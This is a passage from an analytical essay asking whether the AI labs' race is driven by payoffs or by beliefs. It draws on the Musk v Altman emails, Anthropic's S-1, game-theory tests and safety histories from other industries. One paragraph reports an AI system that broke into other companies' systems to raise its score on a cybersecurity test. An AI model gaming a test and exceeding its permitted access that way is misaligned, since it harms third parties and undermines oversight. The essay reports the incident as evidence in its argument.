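Other critics think the field talks about superintelligence too much because the idea is useful to AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argues that if AGI always seems just ahead, companies can ask investors to pay for more data centres now and justify the harm to the climate by saying AGI will solve climate change. The belief that another company will build AGI anyway also gives governments an excuse not to interfere. The institute points to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to make $100 billion in profits.

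In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar James O'Sullivan says that when technology leaders claim progress can't be stopped, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." Repeating this claim also helps make it true. Investors fund the companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be happening there, and other kinds of AI research lose funds and people. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), compares the companies to colonial empires that justified their expansion as a civilising mission and as a defence against worse empires.

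These critics partly blame incentives, because they think the belief spreads where it brings in money and power. O'Sullivan explicitly says the contest is about profit. But the ambition predates the profits. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) traces it to science fiction, which inspired several generations of engineers, and to 1960s mathematicians who imagined machines that improve themselves.

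The belief also wasn't universal among AI researchers. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 of them, cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved greatly since then, so the survey is a poor guide to what is possible, but it does show that this was the culture of a few companies more than of AI research as a whole.

A lawsuit has made it possible to check whether the founders talk about superintelligence differently in private, as one would expect if their public talk were only a sales pitch.

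### Why OpenAI and Anthropic began

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, and later sued it over its shift from a non-profit to a profit-seeking company. A jury rejected the case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the litigation made many of the founders' early emails public. The first email in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* is from Altman to Musk, dated 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and he thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

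Musk's own account also centres on Google. Fortune (2026) reports that at the trial he described a 2015 meeting with Google co-founder Larry Page, who predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and Page accused him of being a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

The emails show that Musk feared Google's AI company, DeepMind. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He thought it much better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind was a real rival, but it built nothing like a general AI in that time.

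Money was a poor reason for researchers to join OpenAI. The lab first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000, while one researcher it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock. But OpenAI was competing for staff from the day it launched, long before it had anything to sell. That day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

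The emails suggest that talk of AGI was more than marketing, because the founders wrote about it in the same terms in private. But they also knew that their ideals attracted people. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the lab should become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". The emails were also selected as exhibits in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so they may contain more high-minded passages than the founders' other correspondence.

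Beliefs and ambitions explain OpenAI's founding better than payoffs do. Many other rich people could have funded an AI lab in 2015, but very few did. The founders stood out because they took both the prize and the danger seriously, and trusted themselves more than they trusted Google. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was spending much more on AI, was less worried than they were, and called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. A reader commenting on the archive suspects that Musk would have found a reason to build AI even without the quarrel with Page, since people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best.

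Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with similar reasons to distrust it. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an account that To Vima republished. In 2017, Amodei considered quitting OpenAI after its co-founder Greg Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei later led work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and felt that Altman underplayed his role. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and couldn't work with Brockman.

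In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public good" companies, which would study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. His sister Daniela, another founder, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something." The Journal's reporting suggests they were doing both, and that safety, trust, power and credit all mattered. None of these was a financial pressure that would have led any competent person in their place to do the same.

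Each group of founders thought AI would be safer in its own hands than in the existing leader's. Any number of companies can believe this about themselves, and each one that acts on the belief adds a competitor. The belief can therefore change material payoffs, because a company with three close rivals has more to lose from a delay than a company with one.

### Why Google waited

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not made it widely available. At a staff meeting that December, someone asked whether the company had missed a chance, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" of a system that gave plausible but wrong answers. The Free Press Journal's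 *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Pichai still attributes the delay to the system's unreliability. ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" at Google, which then sped up its work and launched its own chatbot, Bard.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who left Google in 2022, disagreed with this explanation. "It's not that they were cautious," he said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He thought Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and responded only when it faced a real external threat.

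Both versions are mainly about payoffs. Google had a famous name and a very profitable search business to protect, and OpenAI had neither. A cautious culture may have added to the delay, but it didn't keep Google slow once a rival threatened its business. The episode is therefore good evidence for the incentive explanation, though Google's beliefs about its customers changed at the same time as its competitive position, because it learned from ChatGPT that the public would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes.

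Google's response also weakens the reasoning in Altman's first email. A safer newcomer reduces the danger only if it replaces the leader or makes the leader more careful. Suppose Google's AI would carry a 20% risk of disaster and the newcomer's only 10%. If the newcomer finishes first and Google gives up, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both build their AI and the risks are independent, it rises to 28%. Google didn't give up after ChatGPT. Chatbots would probably have reached the public eventually without OpenAI, but when its founders assumed that AI was coming anyway, they ignored their effect on when it would come and how many companies would be building it.

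### Two companies that chose differently

Apple has trained its own AI models but has not tried to build the most advanced ones. In 2024 it arranged for Siri to pass some questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it agreed to use Google's Gemini models. Apple earns most of its money from devices and can buy AI from whichever company is ahead, so its incentives clearly differ from those of a company that sells only AI. It is harder to tell whether its leaders also believe less in superintelligence.

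Apple's restraint may not have been entirely voluntary either. In a 2016 email in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Brockman wrote that Apple was "a bit desperate" for AI researchers and was offering them $550,000 in cash, but that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. If he was right, Apple had less to gain from trying to win the race, because it couldn't hire the best people.

Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence is nearly the reverse case. He founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and at its launch it planned to sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The belief in a supreme prize is the same as at OpenAI, but Sutskever's view was that a lab should not release products along the way. That view let him change his payoffs by choosing investors willing to wait. Without customers, the company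 can't lose any to a faster rival. It publishes very little, so it is unclear whether it does its research more slowly than it would without rivals.

### Whether investors select the culture

The main objection to the cultural argument is that investors and markets determine which cultures survive. Suppose careful and fast labs start with equal funds, and investors double the fast labs' money every year but give the careful labs nothing more. After five years, the fast labs have 97% of the money, even if nobody has changed their mind. A visitor might then conclude that the field's widespread admiration for speed caused the race.

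OpenAI's history supports this objection. In 2015, its founders described it as free of any duty to make a profit. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) says that OpenAI's researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year, expand from 600 GPUs (specialised chips) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". In December 2018, Musk told his former colleagues to raise billions a year immediately "or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI set up a company that could offer investors limited profits.

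OpenAI published this history to defend itself against Musk, but the emails it quotes are specific and were written at the time. They show a lab adapting to the cost of a goal it had already chosen. OpenAI needed billions because its leaders thought they had to be at the frontier. A lab that studied only how to make AI safe could have managed with much less.

Investors showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty. O'Sullivan describes how Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, the board members who had opposed him resigned, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that investors have the final say. But Microsoft's offer worked only because the staff were willing to leave, both because they held shares in the company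 and because they were loyal to Altman.

Anthropic's case is more mixed. Its founders wanted the company to be 25% market and 75% public good, and within five years they were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's offering document as a plan to automate AI research with AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Market selection should produce companies that reason this way, whatever their founders intended.

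However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes unusual limits on its investors. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Shareholders therefore cannot simply replace the founders with leaders who would develop AI faster. They could refuse to provide more money, but Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. It has, however, promised to spend several times that amount on computing power. If Anthropic is racing, its leaders are freer to stop than the objection implies, at least for a while.

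Investors also act on beliefs. Nobody has sold a superintelligence, so what investors expect to earn from one depends on the same stories that the AI Now Institute criticises. In March 2025, according to a report the institute cites, Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without a product. Its investors accepted its refusal to compete for customers, presumably because they expected large returns from superintelligence. Investors therefore favour belief in superintelligence more strongly than they favour quick releases, and part of the question becomes what funders believe rather than what labs believe.

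The objection is strongest for the years since about 2017, when computing became so expensive that labs needed large investors. It does little to explain why OpenAI's founders started a non-profit in 2015.

### How a norm becomes a payoff

Culture can also create incentives that favour caution. For example, when recruits tell rival companies which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies have a reason to adopt it. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top", and insists that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

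The mechanism works because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care how their employer behaves. Suppose a researcher would accept $200,000 less a year to work at a lab with a certain safety practice. A rival without the practice must pay $200,000 more for the same person, or $100 million a year more for 500 such people. If the practice costs less than that, the researchers' norm gives even an executive who cares only about profit a financial reason to adopt it.

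Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* likewise reports that the company's emphasis on safety helps it win large business customers, who have their own reasons to want a reliable product.

The evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it gives a safety-minded company a reason to compete at the frontier. He acknowledges that the effect is stronger for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. So a company that wants to improve its rivals' behaviour has a reason to stay ahead of them, which can mean racing.

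The effect also probably works better for some practices than for others. Publishing a safety test requires little sacrifice and may please recruits for years. Delaying a model by six months could lose a lab its lead, and many researchers want to work where the best models are. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's offering document to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Labs may also abandon a practice that attracts recruits. OpenAI's early openness helped it recruit in 2015, but within weeks Sutskever was planning to give it up.

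## How to tell the two explanations apart

If researchers dislike haste enough to accept lower pay at a careful lab, every lab that hurries has to pay more to hire them. Someone could even object that there is no real difference between explaining the race by incentives and explaining it by beliefs. Every incentive works through belief, because a prize attracts only people who think they can win it. Norms can also be counted as incentives. If colleagues would look down on a researcher for rushing, their disapproval can be subtracted from the researcher's payoff. Either explanation could then fit any behaviour.

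Behaviour alone can fit either explanation. *Measuring Expectations*, by the economist Charles Manski (2004), gives an example from the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. If the sum is $12, the three selfish types offer $3, $6 and $6. The three who care equally about both players' payoffs offer $6, $6 and $8. Two types from each group offer an even split, so that offer doesn't reveal whether a proposer is fair or selfish.

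A lab might hurry because the prize is huge or because it overrates a small one, so its speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right. An analyst who assumes that labs judge the danger correctly may conclude that they don't care about it, when they have actually underestimated it. Manski describes a similar mistake in research on education, where economists who wrongly assume that students consider their own ability when predicting their earnings can conclude that students don't care about earnings.

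### What would change the race

Explaining a race by incentives leads to different forecasts than explaining it by beliefs, even though, as the objection shows, one can describe any race either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat a cause as something one could change in order to change its effect. On this view, we can compare incentives with beliefs by asking what would happen to racing if one of them changed and the other stayed the same.

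This answers both parts of the objection. People have to notice a new fine before it affects them, but they don't have to change their minds about AI. A colleague's contempt can influence a researcher, but it isn't a material payoff, because it could disappear without any change in money, power or safety.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied a case in which both norms and payoffs varied. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected United Nations officials in Manhattan from parking enforcement, so only their own norms restrained them. Officials from countries with high levels of corruption ran up significantly more unpaid violations than the others. In late 2002, the city began taking the diplomatic plates off vehicles with more than three unpaid violations, and violations fell by about 98%. Norms therefore affected behavior when everyone faced the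 same payoffs, but changing the payoffs also had a large effect, even though the officials came from the same countries as before.

### Why there may be no percentage

The question of how much of the racing comes from payoffs and how much from beliefs may have no answer.

In a 1974 article about heredity and environment, the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why we can't always measure how much each of two causes contributed (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, because neither man could have built any of the wall alone.

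Suppose a lab skips ten weeks of safety testing only if the prize is large and the lab distrusts its rivals. Removing either condition would restore all ten weeks. If we measure each condition's share of the racing by how much testing its removal would restore, each accounts for 100%, and the shares add up to 200%.

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by explaining the differences between cases instead. Imagine two industries whose labs all follow the same rule in deciding how much to test. In the first, every lab faces a large prize but only half of them distrust their rivals, so all the differences in testing come from trust. In the second, every lab distrusts its rivals but only half face a large prize, so all the differences come from payoffs. Lewontin argued that such an analysis describes the mixture of cases that happens to exist and can't show how the causes work in general.

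Giving each cause a percentage makes sense if the effects add up. If a large prize always removed six weeks of testing and distrust always removed four, the prize would account for 60% of the ten weeks lost. Lewontin argues that researchers often assume effects add up without good evidence. In the fruit-fly data he reproduces, the genetic type that survived best at one temperature was often not the best at another. Gan's estimate for AI labs had the same problem because the share due to the contest depended on the order of the calculation.

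Lewontin worried mainly about the practical mistake of assuming that a heritable trait can't be changed. A trait can be completely heritable in a population, meaning that genes account for all the differences, yet a simple change of environment could still transform it. Some inherited disorders of metabolism, for example, can be treated this way. Similarly, even if payoffs account for every difference in speed between today's AI labs, a change in their shared beliefs could still slow them all down.

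The philosopher Robert Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment for a single organism's traits, but says that one of them may account for more of the variation across a population. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, all in the same race, so calculating how much of the variation among them is due to incentives or beliefs would not mean much. We can still ask what would happen if either the incentives or the beliefs changed.

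### Six tests

The table lists six situations in which the two explanations make different predictions. The last column shows whether the outcome would differ between a trust dilemma, where each lab does best by matching its rivals, and a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by hurrying whatever its rivals do.

| Test | Prediction if incentives drive racing | Prediction if beliefs drive racing | Do the two games differ? |
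|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors have equal payoffs but different beliefs** | All race about equally | Speed varies with belief | Yes, if the beliefs are about rivals |
| **A law makes haste more costly** | Racing falls soon, even if opinions don't change | Racing falls little until opinions change | Yes, if the penalty is small |
| **The date racing began** | When the prize grew or a rival came close | When the belief or ambition spread, perhaps before there was money or a rival | No |
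| **A lab learns that it was wrong about a rival** | Little change | Racing falls | Yes |
| **New leaders take over a company** | Little change | Speed follows the new leaders' views | No |
| **One company slows down alone** | Rivals keep going, or slow only partly | Rivals follow, if they notice and believe it | Yes |

A trust dilemma is only one version of the belief explanation, which is why the third and last columns don't always match. In a trust dilemma, even a new chief executive who disliked hurrying would still hurry if every rival did. The cultural version predicts that the company would slow down under that executive.

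Real labs rarely have equal payoffs. Even if they did, an observer would need to look at each lab's decisions separately because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. Suppose ten labs have the same payoffs, and each independently has a 10% chance of having a leader who dismisses the danger. There is about a 65% chance that at least one lab has such a leader. If the other labs then hurry to keep up, an observer will see all ten moving fast and may conclude that beliefs make no difference.

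Payoffs are much easier to control in an experiment than in the real race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Every pair faced the same competition, but the maximum risk to the unsafe player was 10%, 60% or 90%. This design isolates the effect of one payoff. To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter would have to keep the stakes the same and give players different information about their opponents.

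A small legal penalty for hurrying can help distinguish the two games. In the earlier table for two labs, a lab got 4 for hurrying alone, 3 if both held back, 2 if both hurried and 1 for holding back alone. If we treat these ranks as amounts, and a law takes half a point from any lab that hurries, each lab still does better by hurrying. It gets 3.5 instead of 3 if the other lab holds back, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other lab hurries, so the law doesn't change what either lab does.

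Swapping the top two payoffs turns the game into a trust dilemma. Without the law, a lab holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. The law lowers that threshold to 25%. A penalty that makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore end a race between labs that partly trust each other. So a large response to a small penalty isn't good evidence for the incentive explanation, although people might read it that way.

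One test of a proposed cause is whether it was present when the race began. *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies this test to a common justification. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers who have to explain their work now answer that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began." Competition with China therefore can't be the original reason for the race, though it could be a reason to continue. The test doesn't count against rivalry in general, because OpenAI's founders already had Google in mind as a rival, and Altman's first email to Musk was about getting there before Google.

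Under the incentive explanation, a race can also start before there is much money to win, because in Abraham and colleagues' model the approach of AGI can be enough. But someone has to judge how close AGI is, so it is hard to tell which explanation fits a race that begins after a new forecast.

One test is whether a lab slows down after learning that it was mistaken about a rival. The result is clearest if the lab does slow down, which suggests that the mistaken belief was driving it. If it doesn't, the belief may still have mattered, because a race can create interests that keep it going after its original cause is gone. The United States, for example, kept building missiles after the missile gap with the Soviet Union proved false.

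If a new chief executive arrives with clearly different views from the last one but soon adopts the old pace, that would be good evidence for incentives, especially if the company was losing customers or funding in the meantime. A company that keeps racing under a new chief executive is weaker evidence without that difference in views. Boards and investors usually choose a successor who shares their aims, so the new leader may simply believe in the race as much as the old one did.

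Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the opponents aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone tests the same claim in reverse, since we can see whether its opponents become less likely to race.

The size of the rivals' slowdown also matters. In Gan's model, which uses only payoffs, the other two labs slow down somewhat when one does, so one version of the incentive explanation already predicts a modest slowdown by rivals. Only a slowdown close to the first company's own would be strong evidence for shared beliefs.

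### Which game a leader is playing

A leader's own estimates imply which of the two games that leader is in. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning the race with a safe AI is worth W, losing to a rival's safe AI costs W, and a disaster costs D. The chance of disaster is q if anyone builds superintelligence, and if nobody does, both sides stay at 0. Building alone is worth

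(1 − q)W − qD,

which is below 0 if

q > W/(W + D).

If the probability of a disaster is above a certain threshold, a side would rather not build if its rival doesn't, so the game is a trust dilemma. The threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that nothing else changes while both sides wait.

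The formula is useful for checking what people say. A chief executive might put the danger at 20% and think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. That executive should accept a pause if inspectors could show that every rival was pausing too, even with no penalty for breaking the agreement. Refusing would suggest that the executive doesn't believe the 20% or values winning more than stated. The second possibility is plausible because, as a commenter on the post points out, fast progress could decide whether a person dies of old age or lives for a very long time. That might make winning worth far more to an executive than to the public.

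### Excuses, cheap words and shocks

Ambitious leaders can cite competition as an excuse, so their behavior when that excuse is gone is better evidence than their stated reasons. If a rival offers a pause that outsiders can verify, a leader who feared that rival should be interested, while an ambitious leader will probably find another reason to continue.

Words of support are also weak evidence because, unlike some actions, they require little sacrifice. Two events on 30 November 2026 illustrate the difference. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day proposing limits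 on how intelligent AI should become. A company might publish such an essay whether or not it intended to slow down.

When people's choices have more than one possible explanation, Manski suggests asking them directly for probabilities. Researchers could ask AI executives how likely their rivals would be to match a pause, then see whether those who give higher probabilities act more cautiously. Manski's work used surveys on subjects like job insecurity, where people had little reason to mislead anyone. AI executives have several reasons to mislead, since a low estimate would excuse their speed. Anonymous answers from employees would probably be more reliable, although employees don't decide how fast their companies move.

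A harder problem is that one event can change both beliefs and payoffs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described how an AI system broke into other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said that AI companies might have to pace development. The breach may have changed his view of the danger, but it also gave OpenAI reason to expect lawsuits, angry customers and new laws if the company carried on as before.

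A comparison with other companies could partly separate these effects. Everyone in the industry learned the same thing about what AI can do, but most companies suffered none of the direct losses. If those companies also became more careful, changed beliefs would be a likely reason. They might also have feared new regulation, so the comparison would work best before any government had responded.

### How much one result should change the answer

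An invented example shows how much these differences in evidence matter. Suppose someone thinks that exactly one of the two explanations is right about a group of companies, and that both are equally likely. One company accepts a costly slowdown. Its rivals have a 60% chance of matching it if beliefs drive the race, but only a 10% chance if incentives do.

If the rivals match the slowdown, the probability of the belief explanation becomes

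0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

The result is strong because the match was six times as likely under one explanation as under the other. If the rivals had merely voiced support, the probability of the belief explanation would have risen only to about 55%, because that response has a 60% chance under the belief explanation and a 50% chance under the incentive explanation.

| What the rivals do | Chance if beliefs drive racing | Chance if incentives drive racing | Probability of the belief explanation afterwards |
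|---|---|---|---|
| **Match the slowdown** | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| **Don't match it** | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| **Voice support** | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| **Don't voice support** | 40% | 50% | 44% |

Statements of support from ten companies would be about as informative as one costly match, but only if each company decided independently. Companies tend to copy each other's public positions, so ten statements in the same week could provide little more evidence than a single statement.

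If rivals don't match a slowdown, the estimate changes less than if they do, because even under the belief explanation they have a 40% chance of not matching it. They may doubt that the slowdown is real, or wait to see how long it lasts. The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who first gave the belief explanation a 20% chance would raise it to 60% after a match.

All of these results depend on a match being only 10% likely under the incentive explanation. If an alarming accident had just given every company a financial reason to slow down, a match might be 80% likely under the belief explanation and 60% likely under the incentive explanation, and seeing one would raise the probability of the belief explanation only from 50% to 57%. A match would also be weaker evidence if observers counted a small slowdown as one, because self-interest alone could produce a small slowdown.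 The chance of a match under the incentive explanation might then be 50%, which would make a match no better as evidence than a statement of support.

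## Similar pressures and different norms in other industries

The best test of the two explanations would be to compare two industries with the same payoffs and different norms. No such pair exists, but engineers, aircraft makers, nuclear operators, geneticists and medieval merchants have all had reasons to cut corners and norms against doing so. Their histories offer some evidence of who upheld those norms and whether the norms lasted when cutting corners became more rewarding.

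### Structural engineers and their licences

A property developer who finishes a building early collects rent sooner, and a contractor who uses less steel can keep the money saved. Structural engineers have to resist both pressures, and their design codes give them target failure rates. The European code aims to limit an ordinary building's chance of failure to about one in a million per year. For a concert hall, where a collapse could kill hundreds, the target is about one in ten million. These targets determine the safety margins in the design rules, but they leave out human error, which causes most collapses. Yudkowsky and Soares had standards like these in mind when they compared AI developers with bridge engineers.

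In the United States, the law backs up the norm. Only a licensed engineer can sign the plans for most large buildings, and a state board can revoke the licence of anyone who signs carelessly. If an engineer refuses to approve thinner beams, the developer can't easily find another who will, because that engineer would be risking a career.

The system can still fail under time pressure. The builders of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City started construction before the design was complete. The steel fabricator then proposed a simpler way to hang two walkways, which doubled the load on one set of connections, and the engineers approved it without calculating the new load. The walkways fell in July 1981, killing 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible. Haste was not the only cause, since even the original connections could bear only 60% of the load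 the city's code required.

Turkey had a modern earthquake code too, but in 2018 its government let owners register illegal buildings for a fee. Earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023, many of them in buildings that didn't meet the code. Turkish engineers knew the same mechanics as engineers elsewhere, so the cause was more likely weak enforcement than ignorance, which fits the incentive explanation.

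### Aircraft makers and the 737 MAX

An airline that buys a fleet of one type of aircraft trains its pilots and mechanics on it, so a manufacturer that loses an order may lose the customer for decades. But the norm that no single failure should be able to cause a crash discourages manufacturers from rushing a design. Regulators uphold this norm by certifying each design, as do passengers who refuse to fly if they are afraid.

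In the 1950s, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and the airline industry had 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 it had four or five a year, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight fell by a factor of about 30 or more. Boeing could not have sold so many aircraft if flying had stayed that dangerous, so caution was in its own interest. This is less clearly true of an AI company whose customers can't see the risk.

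The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and the competition that followed doesn't seem to have reversed the trend towards safer flying. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of deregulated industries, which found that long-term safety records in American aviation and rail improved after deregulation. The researchers warned that staff cuts and financial pressure could still damage a company's safety culture.

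Boeing came under similar pressure in December 2010, when its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing had been considering a new design, but it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time.

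Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that training was needed. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 reported undue pressure. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

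The case is evidence that competition can wear down a strong safety norm, even in a company that faces severe penalties for an accident. But incentives don't fully explain it. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and part of the fix was to make the software compare readings from two sensors the aircraft already had. A well-informed company that cared only about profit would have included that comparison from the start. Boeing hurried because of Airbus, but it left the comparison out because its managers misjudged the danger or didn't hear about it.

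Airbus is an imperfect comparison because the A320 sits higher off the ground than the 737. Larger engines fitted more easily under the A320's wings, so Airbus could move quickly without taking the same risk.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

A nuclear plant earns money only while it is running, so its owner may be tempted to postpone repairs. Until 1979, American utilities mostly dealt with this temptation separately. In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they did so because they recognised that the actions of any one utility affect all the others.

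As of 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was sending about 20 inspectors to each site every two years, many of them on loan from other utilities, and grading the site from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot.

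Operators also had financial reasons to listen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, and that INPO's inspections affect the premiums. But operators already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, so money alone had not been enough. Peer pressure doesn't always favour openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

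Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric, is a good test of what peers could achieve against a company that resisted them. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the plant's history in a letter that the company sent to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO had found declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its worst grade, and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive, and the problems continued. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

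INPO had found the problems more than two years before the shutdown but couldn't make the company fix them. Even in October 1987, the chief executive asked INPO's inspectors why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. INPO then took its criticism to the board, and several top executives lost their jobs. The company's peers in INPO helped remove its management, but the regulator's order made that possible.

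Commercial pressure on nuclear plants rose sharply around 2000, when about half of them passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these plants over time with those that kept their owners and found that safety improved at the plants with new owners. Those plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and less radiation exposure among workers, while generating more electricity.

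Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an accident would force them to stop selling power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor shut for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of sales, worth about $1 million at $40 each. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Hausman also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller failures that are presumably correlated with it.

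The improvement itself is doubtful. After correcting problems with the data and methods, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reports a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect if 2008 and 2009 are left out. But neither analysis found that competition had made the plants less safe.

INPO now faces a different kind of pressure as demand for electricity attracts new reactor developers. In May 2025, four presidential orders also called for faster nuclear development. In Gallier's (2026) interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive says the organization has had little communication with some of the newcomers, many of which are designing very small reactors. Others want to protect their designs, so INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements, which it needs before it can talk to them. These companies resemble AI developers more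 than the utilities of 1979 did, since most of those utilities had local monopolies and lost no customers by sharing what they knew.

### Geneticists from Asilomar to the start-ups

The law backed the norms in the engineering, aviation and nuclear cases, but geneticists restrained themselves before there was any law on the matter or any accident.

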